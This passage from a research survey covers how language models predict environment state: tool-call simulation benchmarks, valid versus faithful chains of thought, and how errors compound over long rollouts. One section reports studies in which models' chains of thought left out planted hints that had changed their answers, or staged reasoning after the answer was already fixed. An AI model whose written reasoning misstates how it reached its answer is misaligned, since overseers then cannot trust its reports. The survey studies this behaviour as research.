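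The headline figure of 10 to 23% therefore makes the models' understanding of a tool call look worse than it is. On the larger test set, the median model correctly predicted about two-thirds of the calls that made a single change, and predictions of larger updates failed mostly because every part had to be correct. This accuracy is still poor for a simulator that can read the tool's code.

### A correct reply and the wrong state

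Suppose an agent is practising on a simulated login system. It submits a correct one-time password, and the simulator replies as the real system would but doesn't set the user's "verified" flag. If a later action depends on that flag, the simulator may refuse it for no reason the agent can see. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 made this mistake in the `verify_otp` example.

This is *silent corruption*, where the agent can't tell from the correct reply that the state behind it is wrong. When DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 got the state wrong on calls with three or more changes, the reply was still perfect 50 to 64% of the time. On the larger test set, GLM-5 matched 85% of replies to five-change calls but only 5% of the new states, so at least 80 of those 100 calls had a correct reply and a wrong state.

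Replies are easier to predict because they often depend on very little. A tool may always return "Task marked as completed" when it succeeds, and a model can copy that sentence from the code without working out the updates. A test that compared only replies would greatly overrate these models as simulators.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax had less silent corruption in the original benchmark, mostly because their replies failed the exact match. They often returned only the message, such as "Security not found", without the structure the tool puts around it. On rejected calls, Claude matched just 15% of the replies but got the state right every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer as simulators because their errors are more visible. This seems doubtful, since the structure is missing whether or not the state is correct. Detecting a mismatch also requires the real tool's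 reply, and anyone who has that could use the real tool instead.

Silent corruption also varies in seriousness. Qwen's verification time was 34 seconds late, which counts as a wrong state just as a missing "verified" flag does. Either error could matter only if something later reads the field.

### Simpler worlds and other ways of asking

The same models can predict single steps almost perfectly when the world is simple. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text description of a grid of rooms and objects and the effects of six possible actions. It then asked where an agent would end up and which way it would face. After one to three actions, GPT-5.4 was right 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right every time. By comparison, they scored 22.7% and 17.3% without reasoning on the EnvSimBench calls that changed something.

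The grid is a much easier test. The answer is only a position and a direction, the rules are short, and there is no clock. If nothing blocks the agent, a model can ignore the layout and add up the moves. But the result shows that current models can apply a transition rule accurately, so their failures on EnvSimBench must have a more specific cause, such as difficulty reading unfamiliar code or keeping track of side effects.

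Accuracy also depends on the question format. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open-weight models on problems with formally specified actions, much like the rules for moving blocks. The models were right 46% of the time on average when they had to write out the result of an action, and 83% when they could choose from several answers. The 83% figure is of limited use for predicting performance in a rollout, where the model isn't given a list of possible next states.

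The highest reported result for a single model using a chain of thought and no extra help is 76.2%, from Qwen3.5-27B. The same model correctly listed all the legal actions in a state only 39.2% of the time. This task is harder, since one omission makes the answer wrong, but it matters for rollouts because a simulator must also identify when an action is impossible.

Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed next state was correct. For the Qwen3.5 models, the probe was right 88% of the time. In 45% of cases it was right when the model's written judgement was wrong. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but its results show that the activations contained useful information missing from the models' answers.

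Even commands that change nothing can be hard to predict. In *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), four models had to say exactly which documents a database query would return. Their accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 92.1%. The models also got 10 to 31% of the questions wrong when they had written the queries themselves, so an agent that can write a working command doesn't necessarily know what the command will do.

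Training on a particular environment can raise these scores considerably. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on recorded transitions from a text game about household tasks. These models predicted more than 99% of next states exactly, compared with 77% for the best model they only prompted. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a rise from 16.8% to 76.2% in the same game after reinforcement learning, but this was measured with the same reward used in training.

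### Following the rope

A model may also predict an outcome correctly without working out how it comes about. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested this with pulleys. A pulley system's *mechanical advantage* is the distance you pull the rope divided by the distance the load rises. With an advantage of 4, pulling four metres of rope lifts the load one metre, using a quarter of the force needed to lift it directly. Psychologists have long used pulley problems to study how people picture a machine's parts moving. But systems with more pulleys tend to have a higher advantage, so counting the pulleys also gives a rough estimate.

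In the first of three studies, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of pulley systems from 810 diagrams, given as drawing code that lists the position of each part. The true advantage ranged from 1 to 5. Robertson and Wolff added pulleys that only redirected the rope, so counting pulleys wouldn't give the exact answer. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values. The models' estimates tended to rise with the true advantage, and they ignored rope thickness and ceiling height, which are irrelevant. The number of pulleys was the best predictor of their answers. Once the researchers accounted for this and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still clearly rose with the true advantage.

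In the second study, the models compared each working system with the same parts scattered at random and chose which had the greater advantage. They chose the working one 81% of the time, but their explanations were less convincing. In one case, GPT-4 picked the right system but said it had more pulleys, when both had three.

In the third study, the broken systems looked properly connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the load. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus chose the working system only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. They also didn't consistently get the same pairs right when the researchers swapped left and right.

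A model that traced the effect of the pull through the system would predict that the load stays still in both kinds of broken machine. The models succeeded when the parts were scattered but failed when they were connected, which suggests that they were responding to whether the diagram looked orderly. Trouble reconstructing a picture from coordinates could have contributed to the failures. The question in the third study may also have misled the models, because it asked which system would move the block "with LESS force", as if both would move it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The third study's design would still work on newer models, because the two systems in each pair have the same number of pulleys and differ only in whether they can lift the load.

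## Chain of thought as a sequence of predicted states

A chain of thought is a rollout when the model writes a series of predicted states and works out each one from the last. Many chains of thought don't meet this definition. Some list only actions. Others describe every state, but the model may have reached its answer without using them. A reader can't tell from the text alone which parts the model relied on.

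The English wording of a chain of thought can also be a poor guide to what the chain stores. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning *tokens*, which carry a computation from one forward pass to the next, from reasoning *text*, which is what those tokens mean to a person. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that chains for multiplication problems worked about as well when only the numbers and symbols were kept. Replacing the numbers with special tokens that mean nothing to a reader also worked, though somewhat less well on problems with larger numbers.

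### Valid and faithful

A trace is *valid* if its states and moves are correct for the environment. It is *faithful* if the written steps led the model to its answer. The two properties are independent, as the task of reversing the three-block tower shows.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | The model works out each move from the last state it wrote and arrives at the correct six-move plan. | The model recalls the six-move plan from training. It writes correct states beside the moves but doesn't use them. |
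| **Invalid** | The model lifts B while still holding A, takes its own word that A is now on the table, and arrives at the impossible five-move plan. | The model writes the same impossible move, then gives the correct six-move plan anyway. |

Three of the four cases end in a correct plan, and the other could have too if a later mistake had cancelled the earlier one. So we can infer little from a correct answer about which case occurred.

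Researchers often use "faithful" for both properties. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) sets out the difference in symbols. Let $e_1$ be the problem, $e_2$ the written reasoning and $f(e_1, e_2)$ the answer. A weak definition asks only whether the reasoning and the answer match the correct ones, which is closer to validity. A stronger one asks what happens when somebody changes $e_2$ so that it no longer fits $e_1$. There are two extremes:

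$$f(e_1, e_2) = g(e_2) \quad \text{(the answer follows the written steps)}, \qquad f(e_1, e_2) = h(e_1) \quad \text{(the answer ignores them)}$$

Real models fall somewhere between. Even a perfectly faithful blocks planner has to look back at the problem to see what the goal is.

### How to test each one

Checking validity requires a tool that applies the rules. For plans, researchers can use VAL, a validator that reports the first failing step and the preconditions that did not hold, according to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026). For the impossible plan above, VAL would report step 2 and the unmet precondition "the hand is empty". VAL checks only the moves, so checking a trace also requires comparing every written state with the one the simulator computes.

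*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) checks traces with the proof assistant Lean. A trace can fail this check because of a bad step in a branch that the model later abandoned, even if the final proof is correct. Anyone who reports a share of "invalid traces" therefore has to say whether errors in abandoned branches count.

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful by cutting it short or altering a line, letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits with a predictable result, which are the most informative. Suppose the model has written "the hand holds B; A and C are on the table", and we change this to "the hand holds C; A and B are on the table". If the model relies on that line, it should now put C down, but if it is following a plan it already had, it will stack B on A.

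An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the altered line, or it may have detected that the line conflicted with the problem and corrected the error.

### Right plans from wrong searches

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on reasoning that a program can verify, because nobody has a strict checker for ordinary English reasoning. The task is to find a path through a 30×30 maze. Each training example contains a maze, a log of a search for the shortest path, and the path itself.

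The logs come from A*, a classic search algorithm. A* keeps an *open list* of cells it might explore next, and always picks the one with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from $n$ to the goal. When it finishes with a cell, it writes a "close" line and moves the cell to a *closed list*. For each free neighbour it writes a "create" line with the neighbour's position, $g$ and $h$. A "create" line is therefore a one-step prediction, namely that a single move from here leads to that cell. The log as a whole records many partial rollouts, since the search jumps from branch to branch.

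A validator replays the log and rejects it if, for example, a step enters a wall or closes a cell that was never open, or if the log leads to a different path from the one in the answer. The models had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. For some models, each maze in the training data came with a "swapped" log from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze.

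| Mazes used for training and testing | Logs in training | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Loops possible | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Loops possible | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Models trained only on correct logs sometimes produced correct paths with invalid logs, more often on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, at the lengths used in training, 87.9% of correct paths had a valid log. On mazes that needed the longest searches, 16.2% of paths were correct, and 51.8% of those correct paths had a valid log.

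More surprisingly, training on swapped logs, which contain no information about the maze being solved, worked as well as training on correct logs or better. Swapped logs did much better on mazes with possible loops, and a second training run reproduced the gap (86.8% against 64.9% for correct logs). Mixing the two kinds was worse than using either alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggested that the logs' consistency matters more than their correctness.

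They then applied reinforcement learning, the usual last stage in making a reasoning model. In the model trained on correct logs from mazes with possible loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% while the share of valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on loop-free mazes, validity hardly changed. Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make the logs less valid, but it can, because the reward doesn't depend on their validity.

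*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same research group, argues against reading such tokens as thoughts. The maze results support that conclusion less well than they first appear to, because the baseline was weak. A 380-million-parameter model trained without logs solved only 10% of the mazes, so almost any kind of log could have improved on it.

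An appendix to *Beyond Semantics* repeats the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already been trained on ordinary text. After fine-tuning on loop-free mazes, it solved 99.7% of them with no log, 100% with correct logs and 98.0% with swapped ones. On a different type of maze, with longer corridors, the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. In both tests, every correct path from the model trained on correct logs came with a valid log. Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with those of the small models, but swapped logs no longer helped, which had been the most striking effect. Correct logs did help in these two tests, but on cave-like mazes the model did best with no log (61.5%, against 53.4% with correct logs and 38.1% with swapped ones).

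### Useful traces that fail the check

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models on generated arithmetic word problems. Each line of the trace computes one quantity from earlier ones, which makes the trace closer to a single rollout than a search log is. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test problems had up to 23. A model that always answered "0" would score about 15%.

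| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Here the network scored slightly lower with swapped traces than with no trace. The scores above 80% come from short problems, which it can solve without writing anything useful.

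The scrambled traces begin with the tokens of the original opening sentences in random order, and the model learns to write traces like this itself. None of its traces passes the checker. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. The scrambled part keeps the names and numbers, and the remaining sentences are intact, so an invalid trace can substantially help the model solve problems.

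The model trained on correct traces showed the same drift as in the mazes. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did, and slightly more than half of those invalid traces had no formatting or arithmetic error but used the wrong quantity. In one of the paper's puzzles, the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21, so a line that adds manatees when it should add glands still gets the right total. This is a serious fault in a simulator, because the line would give a wrong prediction if the number of glands changed and the number of manatees stayed the same.

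These are tiny models trained from scratch on a single task. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from them to frontier systems, and the Qwen results show how much results can differ with a larger, pretrained model. Still, the tiny models establish that training on perfectly valid traces doesn't guarantee valid traces on harder problems.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers have mostly studied faithfulness in deployed models by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues such as an authority's supposed opinion. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

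In 2025 Yanda Chen's team at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

Young repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and models switched to it 10,276 times. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%. Models mentioned a hint about stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but they mentioned a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

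DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Even on identical outputs, one automatic classifier gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another 82.6%. The two studies therefore do not establish that models became more honest.

Hint tests also don't quite measure whether a model uses its chain of thought to simulate. A chain can leave out the professor's opinion and still contain a real calculation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this kind of incompleteness accounts for part of the measured unfaithfulness. In addition, a multiple-choice question about history doesn't require a model to predict a sequence of states. Researchers need tasks that require such a computation to find out whether the model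 performs it through the states it writes.

### When the steps carry the computation

The main reply to the sceptics is that models rely on the chain when they can't do a task without it. METR, which evaluates frontier models, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* in August 2025. The paper suggests treating the chain more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning.

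In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut short the chains of a 175-billion-parameter model. On three sets of easy science questions, the chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, where the chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model benefited from the chain's content and not from the extra computation that blank tokens can in theory provide.

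Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the effect of difficulty more directly. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, changed a number in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The altered chains ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school word problems and 64.5% of the time on harder multi-step arithmetic. The size of the numerical error made little difference, and a Llama model showed a similar rise, from about 12% to 78%.

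A 7-billion-parameter model with reasoning training followed planted errors much less often, in 3 to 17% of cases depending on the test set. The model may be detecting the errors, or its output may depend less on the chain of thought. Jia and Mu tried to distinguish these explanations with an AI judge. Among Gemma's continuations that did not go wrong, the share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions, so only the count of wrong answers is reliable.

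Larger reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a chain of thought, it compared two predictions of the model's final answer, one from a probe that reads the model's activations and one from a second language model that sees only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe's predictions were much better from the start. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted one option with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

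On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text reader both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between their rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two still improved at noticeably different rates on hard questions.

This correlation fits the idea that models reach hard answers through the written steps, but the answers could also come from a hidden computation that runs in parallel with the text. Jia and Mu's edits are better evidence that the steps affect the answers, though only for small models. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that chains of thought help models solve hard problems.

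The case that a model uses its chain of thought is stronger than the case that the English in the chain describes what the model is doing. A fixed number of layers may force a model to store intermediate results in its tokens, but those tokens don't have to form correct sentences about the world. The scrambled arithmetic traces were necessary even though they were unreadable. The difficulty of a problem is therefore a reason to expect that the model uses its chain, but not that the chain is valid. In the mazes and the arithmetic problems, validity was lowest on the hardest problems.

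### What a long valid plan shows

When researchers can't check a model's reasoning trace, they check the plan it produces. PlanBench was the standard test for several years. Its prompt, reproduced in *ARBOR* (2026), states the rules of the blocks world in everyday sentences. The blocks problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves, and by 2024 o1-preview solved nearly all of them.

In 2025, Corrêa and colleagues set much larger problems, which also test whether models depend on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many when random strings replaced the names, but older models' scores dropped more. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved tasks to none, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152.

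Renaming doesn't fully disguise a problem, since Gemini's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including the blocks world and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But it never identified the other four, and its total on those fell only from 141 to 134 after renaming, so recall of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its performance on them.

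It is less clear how Gemini did it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) notes that Google's public interface returns a high-level summary of the model's thinking, not the full chain. Outsiders can learn from a summary that Gemini takes all the towers apart first, but not whether every intermediate state was right.

VAL computes the states independently, so it can confirm from the plan alone that every move was legal and the goal was reached. How much the model had to keep track of depends more on the domain than on the plan's length. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* includes tasks whose shortest plans range from 2 to 63 actions. The long plans for a robot with two grippers repeat a simple pattern, while short plans for moving blocks can require careful reasoning about goals that interfere with each other.

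The longest valid plan that Corrêa and colleagues report has 1,729 steps, which GPT-5 wrote for a domain about running a lift. A planner can serve the passengers one at a time by going to each passenger's floor, letting them in, going to their destination and letting them out. Each move then depends on little more than where the lift is and whose turn it is. Writing 1,729 legal steps is still impressive, but it may require keeping track of only a very small state.

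Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains with repetitive plans. It solved all 45 tasks in one of them and 44 in another, compared with 15 in Sokoban, where each push changes which moves are possible later. Sokoban is hard even with perfect state tracking. The best conventional planner, which tracks the state exactly, solved only 22 tasks, so Gemini's low score may not be due to poor state tracking. Finding the first illegal move in a failed plan would help distinguish poor state tracking from difficulty finding a solution, since a model can fail to find a solution without making an illegal move.

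A more direct approach is to ask the model about the dynamics. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examines whether models that plan well can also classify individual actions as valid or invalid. One could also stop a model halfway through a 200-move plan and ask where every block is. A wrong answer would show that the model can produce legal moves without being able to report the full state, but a right answer would be weaker evidence that it had been tracking the state, because it might have worked out the state only when asked.

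## How errors grow over long rollouts

A model can predict single steps almost perfectly and still produce long rollouts that nearly always contain a mistake. How soon they go wrong depends on the error rate per step and on how a mistake affects later steps.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then gets $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. The *horizon length* $H_s$ is the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

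$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}, \qquad H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}$$

The approximation works when $p$ is close to 1. In that range, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2 | Under 1 |
| 90% | 7 | Under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

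The top row is roughly where the median model stood on EnvSimBench's tool calls that made a single change.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that the length of task a model can finish may keep growing exponentially while its scores on short tests level off. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks like a negligible gain on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the 50% horizon by ten. The right-hand column is less encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a single rollout, because a model with a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without error can complete only about ten if it has to be right 99% of the time.

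### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that current language models are doomed. If every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, the probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Better training can lower $e$, but unless $e$ reaches zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide that states the formula's condition, "assuming independence of errors".

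*Why We Need World Models for AGI* repeated the argument in May 2026. It recommends replacing the growing text with a world model that updates a compact state and corrects it with feedback from the environment. But this compares a language model without feedback to a world model with feedback. A world model run open-loop also takes its own output as input, and a language model acting as an agent also receives observations, so the advantage seems to come mostly from the feedback.

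Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Dropping either assumption changes the prediction a lot.

Errors need not accumulate if a model can recover from them. Suppose a rollout in the true state goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and one in a wrong state returns to the true state with probability $f$. The share of rollouts in the true state settles at $f/(e+f)$, where as many leave it as return. With $e$ = 1% and $f$ = 10%, that share is about 91% once it settles, however long the rollouts run. The chance that *every* step was right still shrinks towards zero. So a model that repairs its mistakes can give reliable final answers even when a checker that requires every step to be right would reject its traces.

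But a model can correct an error only if it has the information to do so. It can redo a sum it got wrong, because the numbers are still in the text. If it is wrong about what a lever does, rereading its own rollout won't correct the mistake.

Errors may also be concentrated in a few places. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the $n$ tokens into $k$ "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which nearby words largely determine:

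$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. A model that makes errors on 1% of those and none elsewhere gets a 1,000-token text right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if it makes errors on 1% of all tokens. They also suggest that the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the length of the text, $n$, and may eventually stop growing, but acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the error rates on key and other tokens together on one benchmark. This helps less when a model simulates the world than when it writes an essay. Each step of a rollout adds another change of state to get right, so the number of key tokens probably grows in proportion to the number of steps.

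Dependence between errors can also make matters worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches what happens if earlier mistakes in the text raise the chance of new ones. Let $\bar q$ be the error rate after a clean history and $c$ the strength of the effect:

$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q$ = 1% and $c$ = 0.03, the error rate reaches about 4% by step 50. The equation is only an illustration, and its two parameters don't come from data.

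Measured accuracy doesn't follow a simple exponential either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with repetitive tasks such as reversing a list or applying one linear function after another. The independent-error formula fitted badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up along the text and cause a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. For a task of length $n$, the accuracy is then

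$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rn^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

where $r$ is a noise rate, $q$ is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete version. In words, this is the chance that an error with $q$ random components, whose size grows in proportion to $n$, stays below a fixed limit. Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well, but it failed completely in one case.

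*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that performance on repetitive tasks drops sharply, typically between 10 and 300 items. Short tests are a poor basis for extrapolation because before the drop, while performance is still flat, a model looks as if it could go on almost indefinitely.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

To measure how accuracy changes along a rollout, researchers need a task in which a long run is no harder to plan than a short one. Sinha and colleagues give the model a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The task supplies the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model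 only has to keep the state up to date.

The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Each model received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it in 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

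Larger models lasted much longer, although the task needs no extra knowledge and most of the smaller ones could already do a single step. Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore seems to be maintaining a state while doing something else. The scoring counts answers in the wrong format as failures, as well as wrong sums, and these format errors made up around a tenth of answers for most models.

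### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. This could happen simply because the text gets longer, or because the model sees its own earlier mistakes and continues in the same vein. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect *self-conditioning*. They separated the two by editing the conversation:

1. Replace the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of them wrong.
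2. Let the model answer a later turn, such as turn 100.
3. Score whether it updated the total correctly, regardless of whether the previous total was right.
4. Repeat with different shares of wrong answers.

When the history is entirely correct, any drop in accuracy between the first turn and turn 100 must come from the length of the text. Smaller models showed such a drop, but the large models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B hardly did, and were nearly perfect at turn 100. When the edited history contained errors, these large models also became less accurate at turn 100, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Increasing model size had therefore largely removed the errors caused by length, but not those caused by self-conditioning.

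The training objective is a plausible cause. A network trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text should produce more errors after a run of errors. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples.

By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking turned on stayed stable at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result more than a likely continuation, and the system deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

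That last observation limits how far the result applies to rollouts. The starting total and all the words remain in the conversation, so a thinking model can recalculate the sum without relying on its previous answers. In a more complicated world, the model would have to simulate every step again to rebuild the state.

Other remedies helped less. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't remove self-conditioning in Gemma 3 models. Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma at first, but the checks used up its context sooner, and Qwen's thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Majority voting over many answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but this is safe only if those turns contain everything needed for the next one.

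Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping site WebShop and 48% on the household game ALFWorld. These are rough estimates because it is hard to tell which step of such a task was wrong and why.

### How many steps in one turn

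The experiments so far gave the model one word at a time. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six, not even DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Letting models think first raised this limit greatly. The right-hand column below shows the constant accuracy per step that would produce each result.

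| Model | Steps in one turn | Equivalent accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best without a chain of thought | 6 at most | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5 went 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the equivalent accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The estimates are somewhat rough, because the researchers could afford only 20 to 50 runs for each frontier model.

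Adding 2,176 numbers isn't quite the same as simulating 2,176 steps, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, and it never needs the total after step 1,000. In theory, a transformer could learn to add a long list in a single forward pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, in which order matters. Models without a chain of thought couldn't multiply even two matrices, and a chain of thought again helped a great deal. Matrix products can still be grouped, as the shuffled objects could, so neither test requires a model to work out each intermediate state. The turn-by-turn version does, because the next word arrives only after the model has answered.

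All of these scores date from 2025, and there don't seem to be published results of the same test for GPT-6 or the Claude models of 2026. A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), tested the Qwen3 models again on a simpler task, adding one to a counter at each step. The models kept the count correctly where they had failed to keep the running sum. Reliability evidently depends on the work done at each step as well as the number of steps.

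Newer models still lose accuracy on longer tasks of other kinds. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to about a fifth of its score on short sequences, though it fell much less when the model worked through OpenAI's coding tool. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tests agents that use tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged an 88% pass rate per segment of a task, and GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 74%. Over six segments, their pass rates were 47% and 16%. The per-segment averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power gives back the overall pass rates almost by definition, and the match is not evidence of a constant error rate.

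### Replaying imagined plans in the real environment

*From Word to World* (Li et al., ACL 2026) tested fine-tuned models that had to simulate rooms, objects and shops, which requires keeping track of more than the single number in a running sum. It compared the one-step accuracy of one of these models, based on Qwen2.5-7B, with how well whole imagined episodes held up in reality.

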